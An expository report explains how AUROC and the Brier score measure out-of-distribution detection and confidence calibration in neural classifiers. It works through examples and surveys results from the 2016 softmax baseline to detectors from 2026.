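# AUROC and the Brier score as measures of out-of-distribution separability and of the quality of a classifier's certainty

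## Classifiers, unfamiliar inputs and two questions about confidence

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or sentences, into a fixed list of classes. Classifiers built on neural networks usually output a probability for every class, and people may read the largest one as the classifier's confidence in its answer. Researchers test that reading with two measures. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher score for unfamiliarity than a randomly chosen familiar one. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes, so a lower score is better.

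Both questions matter in practice because a classifier can make errors that nobody notices. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) gives the example of a medical diagnosis model that keeps classifying with high confidence when it should pass difficult cases to a human.

### One image, ten probabilities

A classifier for handwritten digits has ten classes, the digits 0 to 9. Its developers trained it on MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. When it receives an image of a seven, the last layer of the network outputs ten numbers called logits, one for each class. A logit can be any real number. In this example, the logit for "7" might be 6, the logit for "1" 3, the logit for "9" 2 and the other seven all 0.

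The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit, which makes every number positive, and then divides each result by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{10} e^{z_j}}$$

Here the exponentials are about 403 for "7", 20 for "1", 7.4 for "9" and 1 for each of the rest, which add up to 438. So "7" gets a probability of 92%, "1" gets 4.6%, "9" gets 1.7% and each remaining digit gets about 0.2%. The predicted class is "7", and its 92% is the maximum softmax probability, the number people most often take for confidence.

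Suppose the next image shows the letter T, which fits none of the classes, and the logits are all low: 1 for "7" and −4 for each of the other nine. Softmax still gives "7" a probability of 94%, higher than it gave the real seven, because the output depends only on the gaps between logits, and "7" leads each of the others by 5. Adding the same amount to all ten logits would leave the output unchanged, so softmax discards anything their low overall level might have revealed about the image.

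The exponentials in softmax make such results easy to produce, since a small addition to one logit can shift a lot of probability. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise into an MNIST classifier, the predicted class got a probability of 91% on average. The deeper cause is that the ten probabilities must add up to one. *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) notes that there is no "none of the above", so every input has to be assigned to some class. A different formula would not help much. *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) places softmax in a wider family of output layers that make the class scores positive and then normalize them, and they all divide the full 100% among the known classes.

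*SmoothOperator* (2026), a paper on recognizing unknown classes, makes the limitation explicit by writing the classifier's output as $p(y \mid x, y \in C)$, the probability of class *y* given the image *x* and that the true class is in the known set *C*. The 94% for the letter T then means "if this is a digit, it is very probably a seven". The paper uses a separate score for whether the image is a digit at all.

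An obvious fix is to add an eleventh class for "anything else", but the results depend heavily on which training images developers choose for it. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its examples of "anything else". The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which are similar to cups, but failed for hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes. Li and colleagues think the underlying problem is that a classifier needs to learn only the features that separate its training classes. A network trained only to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an airplane as one of the two if the airplane happens to share one of those features.

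### Familiar, shifted and fully unfamiliar inputs

An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same distribution as the training data, as an ordinary MNIST test image does for the digit classifier. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) separates two cases that call for different behaviour. A rotated handwritten seven is a shifted input, because its pixels change but the right answer is still "7". A typeface letter from the notMNIST collection is fully OOD, because its true class is none of the ten digits.

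Many papers call the rotated seven a "covariate shift" and the letter a "semantic shift". *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) illustrates semantic shift with a vision system that is shown a bicycle, which it has no class for, and covariate shift with one that is shown familiar objects at night. At night, we would like the system to keep making predictions, perhaps with lower confidence as its accuracy drops. According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), it should make no prediction for the bicycle.

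Papers disagree about whether shifted inputs count as OOD, which makes them confusing to compare. Ovadia and colleagues count them as OOD. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark that many later papers use, count them as ID because a blurry dog is still a dog. *COOkeD* (2025) does the same because a classifier should be able to handle such images. Zhang and colleagues also define the term formally. Roughly, a distribution is OOD if nearly all of its examples, image and label together, fall in a region where the reference distribution has almost none. Read literally, this definition seems to include very blurry dogs if the training set had no blur, but in practice the list of class names determines what counts as OOD.

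*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that leading methods rely heavily on changes in an image's appearance, so they easily mistake shifted images of known classes for OOD ones. The reliance on appearance that helps a detector spot street numbers among photographs of animals can also make it reject a photograph of a dog in bad light.

Fully OOD inputs are also divided into near OOD inputs, which closely resemble the training data, and far OOD inputs, which hardly resemble it. The standard illustration uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck). In the grouping of Zhang and colleagues, photographs of other objects, such as apples and bottles, are near OOD for a CIFAR-10 classifier, while handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery are far OOD. *Exploiting Local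 Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses this grouping. Whether a dataset is near or far OOD depends on the data the classifier was trained on. For example, CIFAR-10 photographs are far OOD for a digit classifier in the first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022).

Near-OOD inputs are often harder to detect than far-OOD ones. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) study classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes. The best previous AUROC was close to 99% when the OOD images were house numbers and about 85% when they were CIFAR-10 photographs, where random guessing gets 50%. A large, extensively pretrained network raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 96%. Fort and colleagues also reached 96% when they tried the near-OOD task themselves, although they had to remember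 only the ten CIFAR-10 classes and do not claim that this is the limit of human performance.

But the names "near" and "far" are not a reliable guide to difficulty. Zhang and colleagues scored images by maximum softmax probability and got AUROCs of 88.0% on near and 90.7% on far inputs for CIFAR-10, which is the expected order. For CIFAR-100 the order reversed, with 80.3% on near and 77.8% on far. ImageNet's thousand classes are too varied for a clean split by meaning, so Zhang and colleagues assigned datasets to the two groups based on how well detectors did on them, which makes near OOD harder on ImageNet by construction.

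### Turning confidence into an alarm

Detecting OOD inputs requires an OOD score, a number that is higher when an input looks less familiar. The simplest choice is one minus the maximum softmax probability. The seven from earlier gets a score of 0.08 and the letter T gets 0.06, although the T should score higher. This is only one pair, however, and Hendrycks and Gimpel found that OOD examples tend to get lower maximum probabilities than correctly classified ones, even when both are high. The score may therefore be useful for comparing inputs even though the maximum probability is a poor measure of confidence.

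The system then needs a threshold. It flags every input whose score reaches the threshold and lets the others through. Suppose we set the threshold at 0.3 and run 50 letters and 200 digits through the classifier, with these invented results:

| | Flagged (score 0.3 or more) | Let through (score below 0.3) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters (OOD) | 40 hits | 10 misses | 50 |
| Digits (ID) | 20 false alarms | 180 correct passes | 200 |

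The true-positive rate is the share of OOD inputs that the system flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of ID inputs that it wrongly flags, here 20 of 200, or 10%. If we lower the threshold to 0.1, the system might flag 47 letters and 60 digits, which would raise the rates to 94% and 30%. Lowering the threshold can never reduce either rate, so catching more OOD inputs usually means more false alarms.

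These definitions treat OOD as the "positive" class, as Zhang and colleagues do. Some papers treat ID as positive instead, which changes what counts as a false positive. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet and report an average false-positive rate of over 60% for scores based on logits, including the maximum softmax probability. Their false positives are OOD images that the detector accepts as ID, at a threshold that correctly accepts 95% of the ID images. With OOD as the positive class, the same result is a true-positive rate below 40% at a false-positive rate of 5%.

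### Two reasons for doubt

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the labels. For example, different readers would give different labels to a scrawl halfway between a 4 and a 9, and more training data would not settle which digit it is. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. A digit classifier has never been trained on images of boots, for instance, and adding them to its training data would reduce this uncertainty.

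A low maximum softmax probability does not tell us whether an input is ambiguous or OOD. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) demonstrates this with Dirty-MNIST, a dataset that mixes clean digits with deliberately ambiguous ones. A generative network makes each ambiguous digit by blending its internal codes for two real digits, as *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) explains. Both kinds of digit are ID because the classifier trains on both, and the OOD images are pictures of clothing. The researchers scored every image by softmax entropy, which is high when the probabilities are spread evenly over the classes, and found that the scores for clothing and ambiguous digits overlapped heavily. An OOD detector based on this score would therefore flag many ambiguous digits, even though the classifier had trained on thousands like them.

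Ordinary photographs show the same problem. Many ImageNet pictures contain several objects, so more than one label could be correct. Li and colleagues compared these pictures, which are ID, with OOD pictures, and the logit-based scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The networks also failed in the opposite way. They were about as certain on images of striped textures, which are OOD, as on ID images, and detection was close to chance. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) collects a decade of such warnings from other researchers, including van Amersfoort and colleagues, who hold that only aleatoric uncertainty can be reliably read off a softmax output. If that is right, the maximum softmax probability works as an OOD score only because of a tendency in the data, which has to be checked for each new kind of input.

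### Two questions, two kinds of label

We can ask two questions about a classifier's confidence: whether the score ranks unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones, which AUROC measures, and whether the stated class probabilities are right, which the Brier score measures. *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) notes that researchers have studied OOD detection and calibration (the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies) separately, although both are motivated by the idea that confidence should fall when the distribution shifts.

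A classifier's confidence can separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs without matching how often the classifier is right, and the reverse is also possible. A digit classifier might give its predicted class 99% on every digit and 97% on every letter. Its confidence separates the two groups perfectly, but if it gets only 80% of the digits right, 99% is far too high. A second classifier's probabilities could match the observed frequencies exactly on digits, the only inputs where we can check them, while letters receive the same mix of high and low confidences as digits do. Its confidence would then be useless for finding letters.

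Computing the Brier score requires the true class of each image, whereas computing the AUROC requires only a label marking each image as ID or OOD. A letter T has no true class among the ten digits, so a digit classifier's Brier score can't be computed on it. Ovadia and colleagues computed Brier scores on ordinary and rotated digits, but for the notMNIST letters they could report only how confident the networks were and how widely the probabilities spread. Even for the same network, the AUROC is therefore usually computed on a mix of ID and fully OOD images, and the Brier score on ID and shifted images.

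Shifted images, such as blurry photos of dogs, still have a true class, so the Brier score applies to them directly. To compute the AUROC, a researcher must first decide whether they count as in-distribution or OOD. If a detector gives blurry dogs high OOD scores, those images lower its AUROC under the rule of Zhang and colleagues, which counts them as in-distribution, but would raise it for a researcher who counts them as OOD.

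## The 2016 softmax baseline: what AUROC measures

In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability as a baseline for later OOD detectors to beat. They also proposed standard tasks for comparing detectors and AUROC as the main measure of success.

Hendrycks and Gimpel trained ordinary classifiers for images, text and speech, with no OOD inputs in the training data. They then ran each classifier on its usual test set and on inputs from another source, and recorded the maximum softmax probability for every input. The digit classifier was a small network with three layers of 256 units. Its OOD images were handwritten characters from Omniglot, typeface letters from notMNIST, black-and-white CIFAR-10 photographs, and two kinds of random noise. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 they used a larger network, and the OOD images were random noise and photographs from SUN, which covers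 397 kinds of scene.

Accuracy, the share of a detector's decisions that are correct, can be misleading when one group of inputs is much larger than the other. If a system receives 990 digits and 10 letters, a detector that never flags anything is right 99% of the time. Accuracy also depends on the threshold. In the earlier example with 50 letters and 200 digits, the same OOD score led to 88% correct decisions at a threshold of 0.3 and 75% at 0.1. AUROC avoids both problems because it covers every threshold and uses rates calculated separately for each group.

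### Drawing the curve

The ROC curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. Radar engineers developed it during the Second World War, which is why its name refers to a receiver.

Suppose a digit classifier gives five digits the OOD scores 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.45, and gives four letters the scores 0.08, 0.35, 0.50 and 0.60. We start with a threshold above 0.60, which flags nothing, and lower it past one score at a time.

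| Threshold | Newly flagged image | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.60 | none | 0% | 0% |
| 0.60 | letter | 25% | 0% |
| 0.50 | letter | 50% | 0% |
| 0.45 | digit | 50% | 20% |
| 0.35 | letter | 75% | 20% |
| 0.30 | digit | 75% | 40% |
| 0.10 | digit | 75% | 60% |
| 0.08 | letter | 100% | 60% |
| 0.05 | digit | 100% | 80% |
| 0.02 | digit | 100% | 100% |

Each letter moves the curve up by a quarter, and each digit moves it right by a fifth. If every letter scored above every digit, the curve would go straight up to the top left corner and then across, and the area under it would be 1. If the scores were unrelated to whether an image was a letter, the curve would follow the diagonal on average, with an area of 0.5.

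We can divide the area into five columns, one for each digit and each a fifth wide. A column's height is the true-positive rate when the threshold reaches that digit. The heights are 50%, 75%, 75%, 100% and 100%, so the area is their average, 0.80.

### Why the area is a probability

Counting pairs gives the same number. Four letters and five digits make 20 pairs, and the letter has the higher score in 16 of them. In the other four, the letter at 0.08 scores below three of the digits, and the letter at 0.35 scores below the digit at 0.45. So a randomly chosen letter outscores a randomly chosen digit with probability 16/20, or 0.80.

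The two results have to agree because the height of a digit's column is the share of letters that score above that digit. The average height over all the digits is therefore the share of all digit-letter pairs in which the letter scores higher.

The argument also works for whole distributions of scores. Let $S_O$ be the score of a random OOD input and $S_I$ the score of a random ID input, and let $f_I$ be the probability density of the ID scores. When the threshold drops by a tiny amount $dt$ at the value $t$, the curve moves right by $f_I(t)\,dt$, and its height there is the true-positive rate $P(S_O > t)$. Adding up these thin columns gives

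$$\text{AUROC} = \int P(S_O > t)\, f_I(t)\, dt = P(S_O > S_I).$$

The last step holds because the integral averages the probability of beating $t$ over all the values that the ID score can take.

If a letter and a digit have the same score, the pair counts as half. The threshold passes both at once, so the curve moves diagonally, and the area under that diagonal step is half of what it would be if the letter came first. If the letter at 0.35 had scored 0.30, it would have tied with a digit, and the AUROC would have been 15.5/20, or 0.775.

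Statisticians already called this count of pairs the Mann-Whitney or Wilcoxon statistic and used it to test whether one group tends to have higher values than another. *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) explained the connection to radiologists. In its example, one reader rated 109 CT scans, 51 of them abnormal, on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". With only five ratings, many pairs were tied. Counting pairs gave 0.893, exactly the area under the curve when straight lines join its points.

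### What does not change the AUROC

The AUROC depends only on which score in each pair is higher, so changing the scores doesn't affect it as long as their order stays the same. Squaring every score in the example turns 0.60 into 0.36 and 0.30 into 0.09, but the same 16 pairs are still in the right order and the AUROC is still 0.80.

This matters when the OOD score is one minus the maximum softmax probability. Dividing all nine scores by ten would also leave the AUROC at 0.80, but it would raise the classifier's confidence in its answers from between 40% and 98% to between 94% and 99.8%.

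Prevalence, the share of OOD inputs among all the inputs a system receives, does not affect AUROC either. If we copy each digit 100 times, there are 500 digits and still four letters. The letter then has the higher score in 1,600 of 2,000 pairs, so the AUROC is still 0.80. The true-positive rate uses only the letters and the false-positive rate only the digits, so neither depends on the relative size of the two groups. The manual of MedCalc, a statistics program, likewise states that the ROC curve of a medical test does not depend on how common the disease is.

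The number of false alarms does depend on prevalence. At a threshold of 0.35, the system flags three letters and one digit in the original example, but three letters and 100 digits after the digits are copied. Hendrycks and Gimpel acknowledge that AUROC is not ideal when one group is much larger than the other, and also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on prevalence.

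Finally, the AUROC does not depend on which group we call positive, as long as we reverse the score to match. In part of their paper, Hendrycks and Gimpel treat ID inputs as positive and use the maximum softmax probability itself as the score. This reverses both the order of the scores and the direction of the comparison, and the two reversals cancel.

### How precise is it?

An AUROC from nine images is very imprecise. Hanley and McNeil give a formula for its standard error, which is roughly how far a measured AUROC typically lies from the value that unlimited data would give:

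$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_O-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_I-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_O\, n_I}}$$

Here $A$ is the AUROC, and $n_O$ and $n_I$ are the numbers of OOD and ID inputs. $Q_1$ is the probability that two random OOD inputs both score higher than one random ID input, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one random OOD input scores higher than both of two random ID inputs.

The formula needs $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ because the pairs overlap. The letter at 0.08 appears in five pairs and accounts for three of the four errors, so the 20 pairs contain less information than 20 independent trials would. We can estimate $Q_1$ by squaring each digit's share of higher-scoring letters and averaging the results, which gives 0.675. Squaring each letter's share of lower-scoring digits and averaging gives 0.70 for $Q_2$. Then

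$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.16 + 3 \times 0.035 + 4 \times 0.06}{20}} \approx 0.16.$$

If the pairs were independent, the standard error would be only 0.09. It is actually about 0.16, and two standard errors below 0.80 is 0.48, so we can't rule out from this sample that the score is no better than guessing. For the 109 CT scans, the standard error was 0.032. With 10,000 images in each group and the same values of $A$, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, it would be about 0.003.

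A difference of one percentage point between detectors is therefore usually larger than the sampling error on the big image benchmarks. But the formula covers only the random variation in which images end up in the test set. It leaves out the effects of another training run or of OOD images from another source, which can change the result much more.

### Scores that follow a bell curve

It helps to know how far apart two groups have to be for a given AUROC. If the OOD and ID scores are both normally distributed, with means $\mu_O$ and $\mu_I$ and standard deviations $\sigma_O$ and $\sigma_I$, then

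$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_O - \mu_I}{\sqrt{\sigma_O^2 + \sigma_I^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. The difference between two independent normal scores is also normal, its mean is the difference of the means, and its variance is the sum of the variances. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive.

When the standard deviations are equal and the means are one standard deviation apart, the AUROC is $\Phi(1/\sqrt{2})$, or 0.76. It rises to 0.92 at two standard deviations and 0.98 at three. Softmax scores are not normally distributed, since many bunch near zero. But order-preserving rescaling doesn't change the AUROC, so the formula applies whenever some such rescaling would make both groups normal.

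### The results of 2016

The table shows some of Hendrycks and Gimpel's results. The last column gives the average maximum softmax probability on the OOD inputs.

| Training data | OOD inputs | AUROC | Mean confidence on OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SUN scenes | 95% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 97% | 77% |
| CIFAR-100 | SUN scenes | 91% | 56% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 88% | 77% |
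| MNIST | Omniglot characters | 96% | 86% |
| MNIST | notMNIST letters | 85% | 92% |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 90% | 91% |
| MNIST | Uniform noise | 99% | 83% |
| Newswire text | Tweets | 80% | 81% |
| Newswire text | Weblogs | 61% | 93% |

These are mostly good results for such a simple score. If both sets of scores were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 95% would correspond to means 2.3 standard deviations apart. Hendrycks and Gimpel suggest a rough scale, which they call debatable, that rates anything above 90% as "excellent" and anything below 60% as a "fail".

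The AUROC for weblogs is 61%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The classifier labels each word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, and was trained on text from the *Wall Street Journal*. Weblogs are closer in style to newspaper articles than tweets are, so their words are harder to tell apart from the training data, and an AUROC of 61% corresponds to a gap of only 0.4 standard deviations. These words are also what this report calls shifted inputs, because a noun in a weblog is still a noun. If the classifier labels most of them correctly, its 93% confidence may be appropriate, and the low AUROC would be no reason to distrust it.

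The 2016 paper describes the ID group as all test images in one place and as only the correctly classified ones in another. This makes its AUROC figures harder to interpret, because the choice can change them. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested the maximum softmax probability on 56 ImageNet classifiers. The average AUROC was 90.7% for OOD images against correctly classified ID images, but 67.7% against misclassified ones. The 2016 CIFAR-100 network misclassified 21% of its test images. At the averages Krumpl and colleagues found, excluding that share of errors would raise an AUROC of 86% to 91%.

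### Random noise at 91% confidence

The digit classifier's result on Gaussian noise, where each pixel is drawn at random from a bell curve, shows how little the AUROC depends on whether the probabilities are sensible. The classifier's mean confidence on these images was 91%, which would be justified if about nine in ten of its answers were right, but none of the images contained a digit.

Yet the AUROC was 90%, which means that in nine out of ten pairs, the digit received an even higher probability than the noise did. The score separates the two groups fairly well, but within a narrow range near 100%.

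A threshold set by intuition can therefore miss most of the noise images. A rule such as "ask a human whenever confidence is below 50%" would catch fewer than one in five of them, because their average confidence could not be 91% if a fifth of them scored below 50%. To benefit from an AUROC of 90%, a developer would have to look at the scores that real digits receive and set the threshold much closer to 100%.

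Mean confidence on OOD inputs doesn't determine the AUROC either. Both CIFAR classifiers had a mean confidence of 77% on Gaussian noise, but the AUROC was 97% for CIFAR-10 and 88% for CIFAR-100. This is probably because the CIFAR-100 network was less confident about its own test photographs, as it made four times as many errors on them. For the same reason, its AUROC on SUN scenes was no better than the CIFAR-10 network's, although its mean confidence on them was lower (56% compared with 72%).

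Hendrycks and Gimpel also trained a network to recognize phones, the individual sounds of speech, and then mixed background noise into the test recordings. The network's error rate rose only from 29.7% to 30.4%, and its softmax confidence only weakly separated noisy recordings from clean ones. The AUROC was 68% for restaurant noise and 75% for airport noise. A different speech network, whose errors more than doubled on noisy recordings, had reached 98% and 99% on the same two kinds of noise.

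So the softmax score detected noise best where it most harmed the network's performance. That may be what a user wants, but Hendrycks and Gimpel argue that it can be important to notice unusual inputs even when the network still performs well on them. They therefore added a second part to the network that reconstructs the input, and trained a detector on the reconstruction and the network's internal features, using recordings with artificial noise as examples of abnormal inputs. This raised the average AUROC on the speech task from 80% to 97%. A similar detector raised the AUROC on notMNIST letters from 87% to 100%.

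### When the AUROC is below 0.5

An AUROC below 0.5 means that OOD inputs tend to get lower OOD scores than ID inputs. The score still contains information, because reversing its sign would turn an AUROC of 0.2 into 0.8, but it is hard to know in advance that the sign needs reversing.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick and colleagues (2018) found this kind of reversal in generative models, which learn how likely each possible image is under the training distribution. Other researchers had suggested using these models as a safeguard, with the classifier refusing to label any image that the generative model rated very unlikely. Nalisnick and colleagues trained a generative model called Glow on CIFAR-10 photographs and then gave it images from SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs.

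They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits needed to encode each colour value of an image with the model. An unlikely image takes more bits, so this number can serve directly as an OOD score. CIFAR-10 test photographs took 3.46 bits per colour value on average, and images of house numbers took only 2.39. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so a house-number image took about 3,300 fewer bits on average than a CIFAR-10 photograph.

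Averages don't determine the AUROC, because a few extreme images can move them. Nalisnick and colleagues also plotted the full distributions, which show the house numbers as a group shifted toward higher likelihood. So the AUROC for this pair must be well below 0.5 when likelihood is the measure of familiarity. The same thing happened with a model trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, and with two other types of generative model.

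Reversing the score would not solve the problem, because the effect occurs in only one direction. A Glow model trained on house numbers did not rate CIFAR-10 photographs as likelier than house numbers, so a reversed score would fail there. Nalisnick and colleagues trace the effect partly to the variance of the images in each collection, so the correct direction for the score depends on the OOD inputs, which a developer usually doesn't know beforehand.

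AUROC values below 0.5 also occur in recent tests of classifiers. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports results for ASH, a method that removes some of a network's internal activations and rescales the rest before computing a score. On the same far-OOD images for ImageNet, ASH had an AUROC of 95.7% with a ResNet, a standard type of image network, and 44.6% with Swin-T, a newer transformer-based network. A detector's AUROC on one network is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on another.

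### The choice of OOD images

An AUROC depends on the collection of OOD images used to measure it. With the same network and the same score, the 2016 digit classifier's AUROC ranged from 85% on letters to 99% on uniform noise. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the best possible score is the ratio of the OOD density to the ID density at each input, so even that score changes with the collection.

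Krumpl and colleagues tested their 56 classifiers with 21 detectors on eight OOD test sets. The classifiers all had the same architecture but were trained with different methods. The test sets were near, far, extreme (such as handwritten digits for an ImageNet classifier) or synthetic. The category of OOD images explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, more than any other factor. The particular combination of classifier and detector explained another 21%, beyond what either contributed by itself.

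When an OOD test set pools several collections, its AUROC is the average of their separate AUROCs, weighted by the number of images in each. This follows from the probability interpretation, since picking a random OOD image is the same as picking a collection first, with probability proportional to its size, and then a random image from it. Researchers can therefore raise a pooled AUROC by adding easily detected images, without improving the detector.

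Changing the test set does not always change which detector has the higher AUROC. Paplhám and colleagues ranked 14 methods by their AUROC on near-OOD and on far-OOD images for CIFAR-10, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.92, where 1 would mean the same order. For other methods, the order does change. In the CIFAR-100 results in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, the maximum softmax probability has a higher AUROC than ViM, a method that also uses the network's internal features, on near-OOD images (80.3% against 75.0%), but a lower one on far-OOD images (77.8% against 81.7%).

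Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues (2025), in *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework*, note that a detector's performance on a single dataset depends on how researchers divide the data into training and test sets. They propose repeating the test with several divisions. Each part contains all the ID classes in their usual proportions, while each OOD class stays together in one part. Keeping OOD classes together matters for detectors that train on OOD images, because a class that appeared in both training and testing would no longer be unfamiliar to the detector.

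### Test sets that contain familiar images

Some collections of OOD images also contain ID classes by accident. For example, a set of street scenes used as OOD data for a CIFAR-10 classifier might include photographs of trucks, one of the classifier's ten classes. A good detector should give those photographs low OOD scores, but doing so lowers its AUROC because they are labeled OOD.

We can work out the size of the effect with the averaging rule. Suppose a fraction $c$ of the OOD set really consists of random ID images. Each of them has an even chance against another ID image, so the measured AUROC is

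$$A_{\text{measured}} = (1-c)\,A + \tfrac{1}{2}\,c,$$

where $A$ is the AUROC on the images that really are OOD. With 10% contamination, a perfect detector can't get more than 95%, and one whose true AUROC is 95% gets 90.5%.

Under this formula, contamination moves every detector's AUROC closer to 50% but doesn't change their ranking. In practice it could also change the ranking, because the stray images are rarely a random sample of the training distribution. A truck in a wide street scene, for example, looks different from a typical CIFAR-10 truck. A detector that reacts mainly to such differences in appearance would flag the image and score better on it than a detector that recognized the truck.

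Near-OOD sets for ImageNet are especially prone to this problem because few everyday objects fall clearly outside its thousand classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein introduced NINCO, one of the sets now in common use, in a 2023 paper on fixing the evaluation of OOD detection for ImageNet.

The training data can also be contaminated. If a network has already trained on the supposedly unfamiliar classes, detecting them is a different task, so Krumpl and colleagues restricted their study to networks trained only on ImageNet.

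### Near and far OOD in 2026

*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* compares the 2016 baseline, maximum softmax probability, with more than a dozen later scores on the OpenOOD benchmark. Its own method records the range of each internal feature over the training images, then scores a new image by how many features fall outside their ranges or by how far. The table gives the AUROC of the baseline and the highest AUROC of any listed method, all with ResNets. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class version of ImageNet.

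| Training data | Near OOD: softmax baseline | Near OOD: highest | Far OOD: softmax baseline | Far OOD: highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0% | 90.8% | 90.7% | 95.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3% | 81.3% | 77.8% | 88.7% |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3% | 84.8% | 90.1% | 95.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 76.0% | 81.4% | 85.2% | 96.5% |

On far-OOD images, the best later method improves on the baseline by 4 to 11 percentage points. On near-OOD images, the gain is only 1 to 5 points, and on CIFAR-100 it is barely 1. This comparison overstates the newer methods' advantage because the highest values come from several different methods, and anyone choosing one in advance would usually do worse. According to the paper, no method performs best on every dataset and architecture.

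Some detectors start from much larger models. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses CLIP, a model trained on images and captions that can measure how well an image matches a text. The detector compares each image with the names of the known classes and with "negative" texts meant to describe other things. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, its AUROC was 100.0% on handwritten digits and 91.8% on CIFAR-100 photographs. With ImageNet as the ID data, it was 96.7% on textures, a far-OOD set, and 84.2% on NINCO, a near-OOD set.

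These numbers do not show steady progress on the hard cases. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, the CLIP-based detector had an AUROC of 84.2%, well below the 96% that Fort and colleagues reached on the same pair in 2021. It is also unclear how much these pictures differ from CLIP's training data, which came from the web, where photographs of ordinary animals and vehicles are common. A high AUROC may therefore partly reflect that CLIP had already learned what the OOD objects look like.

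## Nine simulated detectors: what AUROC leaves out

Two detectors can rank inputs identically and still be very different to use. *Beyond AUROC & Co. for Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) shows this with nine simulated detectors, arranged in three rows of three, that give scores between 0 and 1. The AUROC is 100% for every detector in the first row, 95.49% in the second and 84.68% in the third, but the histograms of the scores differ widely within each row.

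Detectors 1 and 2 are both in the first row, so each gives every OOD input a higher score than any ID input. The difference is in how far apart the two groups are. Detector 1's average OOD score is 0.90 above its average ID score, while detector 2's is only 0.15 above. (These gaps follow from the study's published figures, by a formula derived below.)

Detector 1 would be easy to deploy. Its average OOD score is 0.90 higher than its average ID score and can't exceed 1, so its average ID score is at most 0.10. This means that at most about a fifth of ID inputs can score 0.5 or more, and by the same reasoning at most about a fifth of OOD inputs can score below 0.5. A developer could set the threshold at 0.5 before seeing any scores and get a usable detector. Detector 2 also has a threshold that separates ID from OOD inputs perfectly, but it lies in a range at most 0.15 wide, and the developer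 has to find it. A guess of 0.5 might flag every input or none.

Detectors 4 and 6, in the second row, put about one pair in 22 in the wrong order. Detector 4's averages are 0.14 apart, so a small change in the threshold or drift in the scores after deployment could change its error rates a lot. Detector 6's averages are 0.62 apart, which makes the exact threshold less important. But if most of its scores are near 0 or 1, many of its mistakes will be too, and no reasonable threshold would correct them.

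### The area under the threshold curve

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object that the usual measures don't capture how performance changes when the threshold does. They therefore plot two error rates against the threshold: the false-positive rate and the false-negative rate, which is the share of OOD inputs that the detector misses. As the threshold rises from 0 to 1, the first rate falls and the second rises. The Area Under the Threshold Curve (AUTC) is the average of the areas under the two curves:

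$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{\text{AUFPR} + \text{AUFNR}}{2}$$

Lower is better, and a detector that gives 0 to every ID input and 1 to every OOD input gets 0.

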